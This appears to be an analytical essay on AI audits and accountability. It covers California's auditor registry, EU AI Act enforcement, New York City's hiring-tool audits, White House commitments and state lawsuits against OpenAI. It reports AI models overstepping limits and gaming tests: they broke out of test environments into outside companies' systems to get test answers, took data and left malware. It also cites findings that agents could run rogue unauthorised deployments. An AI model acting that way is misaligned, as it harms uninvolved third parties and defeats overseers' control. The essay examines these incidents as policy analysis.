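California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and that Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

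The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. The bill would set up a commission by July 2027 to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest. Its seven members would include two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board.

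These rules regulate auditors but largely leave developers unregulated. As of July 2026, California had not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, whereas New York City already required them for automated hiring tools. Under SB 813, failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself create liability. An auditor who writes a dishonest report could lose their registration, but a developer that never orders an audit would face no penalty under this bill.

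The scheme could still reduce false reassurance. Published standards would let a reader check what an audit covered, which is the main thing missing from most claims about testing. The June text required the commission to state prominently on its website that publishing a standard does not mean the state endorses any AI system. The research on drug approvals suggests that some people will still assume it does.

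### The European Commission's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by red teaming, and to report serious incidents. Testing was previously voluntary for these companies in Europe.

The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide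 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can't veto any of this, though it can defend itself and challenge a fine in court. It can also expect the Commission to keep its trade secrets confidential, so the European public may see no more raw evidence than METR's readers did. But the Commission, unlike METR, can act on the evidence it has seen.

The powers have gaps because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption protects a company whose model does harm during a test. The Commission also needs people who can evaluate such models. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, so an official investigation could use skills METR developed over years of voluntary testing.

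### How independent the evaluators are

Both supporters and opponents of regulation have questioned whether the nonprofits are independent. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended. A former Anthropic employee has moved to METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

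Defenders of the ties between outside testers and AI companies say that the field is small and that people who have built advanced models are among the best at evaluating them. This explains the ties but doesn't make them harmless. Accounting was once a small profession too, and accountants wrote rules about conflicts of interest. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors, which is a start, but it means that the companies write the rules.

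Money seems to be a smaller problem for METR. It says it takes no funding from the leading developers, and METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needs access that only the companies can give, and a company might not give access again to an evaluator that embarrassed it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), written with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would run without permission. METR thought the agents could not have made these deployments very robust. It offers some reassurance that METR published this conclusion even though the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, but outsiders can't know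 whether METR softened anything to keep its access.

An independent evaluator with excellent access can still do poor work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that reviewers also need expertise suited to the system and methods that others can repeat. Repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. An evaluator should also test the software around a model, because good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The four questions leave out Solaiman's point about expertise and methods. Even if METR's critics got everything they asked for, including legal powers and public funding, readers would still need a way to tell whether METR had done the work well, and redactions make that difficult.

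Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Apollo was about to become an embedded evaluator itself when it made this admission.

### Testing as preparation for a law

The best reply to the critics is that voluntary audits build the skills and records that a future law will need. A legislature can't sensibly require tests that nobody knows how to run. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's registry was the first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits".

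According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic argued in 2024 that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing, but that nobody yet knew what would work and the way to learn was to try a prototype. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. The company also published a proposed framework for such a law. Evaluators would receive an unredacted risk report, publish a review judging whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate, and be mostly free to publish other concerns.

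Anthropic's proposal would still forbid evaluators to disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so it might not have led to the release of much of the evidence that the company withheld in November. But it would give METR a right to the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily. Anthropic also set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

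The reply holds only if a law does follow. Otherwise the practice runs can go on for years, and each one gives officials another reason to wait. It is unclear whether the United States will pass such a law. Transformer, an AI newsletter, described three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. American officials would then have the power over access and consequences that they now lack. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.

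The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which comes closest to the bank examiners Anthropic had in mind. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

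## What happened to accountability when tests were weak or failed

The critics' fifth premise is that officials accept weak testing where they could have had oversight, and that they do so because the testing has reassured them or the voters. The first claim is fairly easy to check, since laws are public, but the second is hard because officials rarely record why they left a power out of a bill. Four episodes offer some evidence on both: a city law that required tests, a set of promises to the White House, a wave of lawsuits over safety claims, and a summer when the tests did harm.

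### New York City's bias audits

In late 2021, New York City enacted Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that the software will assess them.

The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios". Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scored 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using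 the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes news reports from the summer of 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Sellers made similar claims, and one wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had reported a failure.

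Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. A few audits relied on invented data, including some with randomly generated applicant scores. The most common problem was missing information about the race or sex of some applicants, which affected 83 per cent of the audits.

A small gap in data on applicants' sex can hide a large difference in selection rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 25 applicants did not give their sex. If all 25 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 45 / 125, or 36 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the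 missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent. Even complete data would not show that a tool is fair. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

Most employers posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

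The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. It covers a tool only if the output outweighs every other criterion, overrules human judgement or is the sole basis for the decision. Employers make that assessment themselves, and two could use identical software but only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

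The published audits may also have been the favorable ones. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 they examined. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A lawyer might well advise this, because publishing a bad ratio exposes the client to a discrimination suit, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

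New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office, which could have helped.

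The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and in 2026 it got a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. Law firms have a commercial reason to make enforcement sound imminent, but the department does have more money and staff.

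The law fits the first half of the premise well, since the city required a test when it could have required a particular result, and then barely checked the tests. Misunderstanding explains less of this than one might expect, because two other causes don't depend on anyone misreading an audit. First, Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool. Second, the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies elsewhere, so it put the duty on employers, who often can't see the model or the data behind it.

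False reassurance is a more plausible explanation for the enforcement. Officials read 32 companies' audits and found one problem, which suggests that they took the documents more or less at face value. Job applicants who believed the early headlines would also have had little reason to complain, and the system depended on their complaints. Nobody has measured this effect, and because three-quarters of the test calls were misrouted, a shortage of complaints is poor evidence that people were content.

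### The promises to the White House

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 listed eight promises under a heading about making products safe before the public gets them. The companies would red-team their models, internally and externally, for risks that included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and harm to society. They would also share information about dangers with each other and with governments, protect their model weights, and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple a year after the first group.

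Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well the 16 companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and gave each company a point for every item its own public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red teaming that covered all the promised risks. Eleven companies scored nothing for protecting model weights. None got the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology's capabilities and limits.

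A company with a low score could still have kept its promises, because the companies had agreed to publish evidence for only some of them, and a firm may have good reasons to keep details of its security private. Some points were also too easy to earn. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound although they made no models that produced either. The promises were worded so loosely that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items.

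Wang and colleagues think the more serious failing was that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. A company could sign, do nothing new, and still look responsible. In Bovens's terms, the company was an actor that had made a commitment but had no forum to answer to.

The crucial question for the fifth premise is whether legislators cited the commitments as a reason to wait, and no study appears to have checked the congressional record. The order of events gives some indirect evidence. The commitments were to last only until regulation covering the same issues came into force. About three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Officials presumably found the voluntary testing somewhat reassuring, but they still added a binding duty.

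President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. At the federal level, promises had then replaced a duty, as the critics predict. But the title of the order Trump signed a few days later, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", gives competition as the motive, not a belief that the companies' tests had made the duty unnecessary. An official who thinks oversight will make the country lose its lead can oppose it without believing that the tests are any good.

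The tests may have made the revocation politically easier, since voters might have objected more to scrapping the duty if they had thought that nobody was testing these models. The experiments on voluntary programmes would predict something similar, but the commitments themselves provide no evidence for it.

### Suing over a claim of safety

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical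 advice and helped users plan killings. The state wants civil penalties and limits on the data OpenAI collects from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

Eight more states filed separate suits under consumer protection laws on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, quotes a statement by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". Bird also alleged that the chatbot encouraged people to hurt others and coached them to commit suicide.

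OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, not just one company. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company also said outside experts review its policies and the model's behaviour. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

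That last part of the reply offers the officials who were suing a reassurance about outside checking. The fifth premise would lead us to expect such reassurances to satisfy people in their position. These attorneys general had presumably heard about OpenAI's experts and safeguards before, but they still sued.

The states would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had never described ChatGPT as safe. To win a deception case, a state roughly has to show that a company said something, or left something out, that was likely to mislead consumers about a matter they care about. The critics regard the gap between what a company says about safety and what it knows as a threat to accountability, but here it is also the legal basis for holding OpenAI accountable. The suits also make OpenAI answer to a court, which is a forum in Bovens's sense.

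The law may not encourage better accounts of testing, however. American courts tend to dismiss vague praise as "puffery", a boast that no sensible buyer would rely on. A specific claim that turns out to be false is legally riskier for the company. So a cautious lawyer might prefer "we take safety seriously" to a sentence with a number in it, although readers would learn far more from the number. Similarly, a company that found a danger and then advertised its product as safe is more vulnerable to a charge of deception than one that never looked. Florida's claims of negligence and product liability partly correct for this, because failing to look can itself be negligent.

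Lawsuits can have large consequences. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger safety measures over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. That settlement covered claims from nearly every state, while far fewer have sued OpenAI so far. The states suing OpenAI filed more than three years after ChatGPT's release, over harms that they say have already happened. A critic could fairly say that attorneys general are using general consumer law because legislators have not given anyone the power to check such products in advance. The suits contradict the idea that safety claims make officials complacent, but not the idea that oversight is missing.

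### The tests that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). The models took data during one of these break-ins and left malicious software behind in another. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found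 no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents.

These tests of what models can do worked in the sense that they revealed alarming abilities, but they failed to contain the models. Publicity about testing usually encourages people to think it happens before anyone is in danger, like a crash test with dummies. In these cases, outsiders who had never agreed to take part were hurt.

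The public learned of the incidents mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered them. They have a reason to stress this, since they support the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create licensed outside verifiers. They slightly overstate the point for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public. The point is much stronger for Anthropic, which found the three earlier break-ins only by going back through its records.

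Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI described a test that went wrong, partly with a model it had not yet released. If officials mistook the test for a release, their misunderstanding led them to demand more from OpenAI. The October lawsuits also raised the break-ins, judging by the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

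By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. These would be an early trial of its new powers. If the AI Act's exemption for research and testing protects the companies, the law will be weakest at the stage where these harms occurred because of how legislators drew its boundaries. They may have assumed that testing is harmless, which would be a kind of misunderstanding that the critics have not discussed.

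The response otherwise counts against the fifth premise, but not heavily, because the premise is about how reassuring tests affect oversight, and these tests were not reassuring. At most, the response shows that years of publicity about careful testing had not made officials too trusting to react when testing went wrong. It also gives companies a reason to hide incidents, since those that disclosed theirs now face investigation and one that kept quiet might not. A legal duty to report such incidents would help, provided that it covers tests.

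### Other reasons for weak oversight

Oversight was weak in New York, and in Washington after January 2025. Public misunderstanding is one possible explanation, but there are four others, not all of which apply to both places.

The evidence is most direct for lobbying, at least for New York. The industry's influence shows in the law's definition of a covered tool, and Gerchick and colleagues also link it to the law's omission of disability, pregnancy and age. Lobbying can combine with false reassurance, as when a company tells a legislator that it already tests its product thoroughly. But a lobbyist who argues that a definition is too broad, or that compliance would cost too much, doesn't need the legislator to believe anything about tests. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what lobbyists said in private, because public comments on draft rules show only part of what they said.

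Lack of expertise explains some of the poor enforcement in New York, though the department had a technology office it could have consulted and didn't. At the frontier of AI, the shortage is partly a lack of money. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with foreign governments. A city agency is not going to buy that information. Lack of expertise is also the explanation that is hardest to separate from the critics' own, because an official who can't judge a test report can do little but trust it or ignore it, and one who trusts it has been falsely reassured through lack of expertise.

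Fear of losing a technological race fits the federal case best, as the title of Trump's order suggests. Companies also race each other. Florida's attorney general accused Altman of choosing "the AI race over the safety and security of kids". Competition to release models is one reason outside testers get so little time, so racing weakens the tests as well as the demand for anything stronger. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios another reason for the short testing periods. Because companies give access voluntarily, he said, "you have to stay on their good side".

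The last explanation is the division of power between Washington and the states. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes cities and states acting on their own in the absence of a broad national law, but Local Law 144 has a limited reach and depends on federal law for its force. An employer that publishes a bad impact ratio mainly risks a claim of "disparate impact", the doctrine that a hiring practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without good reason, whatever the employer intended. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. Burrows chaired the federal agency that enforces it and is hardly neutral. But if the attack succeeds, New York's audits could continue unchanged while a bad result mattered much less.

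Dividing power between the states and the federal government can also produce accountability, because states can act when the federal government has not. Nine states have sued OpenAI with no federal law to rely on. Of the eight that sued in October, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, while the Republican White House prefers the industry to police itself, so the disagreement over AI companies is evidently not just between parties.

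### What the four cases leave out

Local Law 144 partly supports the fifth premise. Officials accepted weak tests and then misjudged them, although lobbying and limited jurisdiction explain much of the law's design. The federal commitments led to the outcome the critics predict, but apparently for a different reason. The lawsuits and the response to the break-ins are evidence against the premise.

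Tallying these cases would be a poor test of the premise that false reassurance prevents oversight, because they are not a random sample. They are on record because a comptroller investigated, researchers kept count, a state sued or a company confessed, and each of those is itself a form of scrutiny. If false reassurance does prevent oversight, it probably does so most often where nothing happens afterwards. For example, a legislator's aide might skim a system card, be impressed by its length and move on to another subject. No bill would result, so there would be nothing to study. A collection of public controversies will therefore tend to make the premise look weaker than it is.

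Four cases would be too few even if they were a random sample. Suppose reassurance about tests were the decisive reason for one in five decisions to do without oversight. That would make it an important cause, yet the chance of finding no example among four such decisions would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. Also, somebody clearly decided to do without oversight in only two of these four cases.

A better study could start by collecting every bill in the American states over several years that would have required outside testing of AI, including the many that died in committee, and recording the reasons legislators and witnesses gave for and against each. If opponents often cited the companies' own tests, and bills failed more often when they did, the premise would have the support it now lacks. Because hearings don't record why some bills are never drafted, the researchers would also need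 to interview the staff who decide which bills get written.
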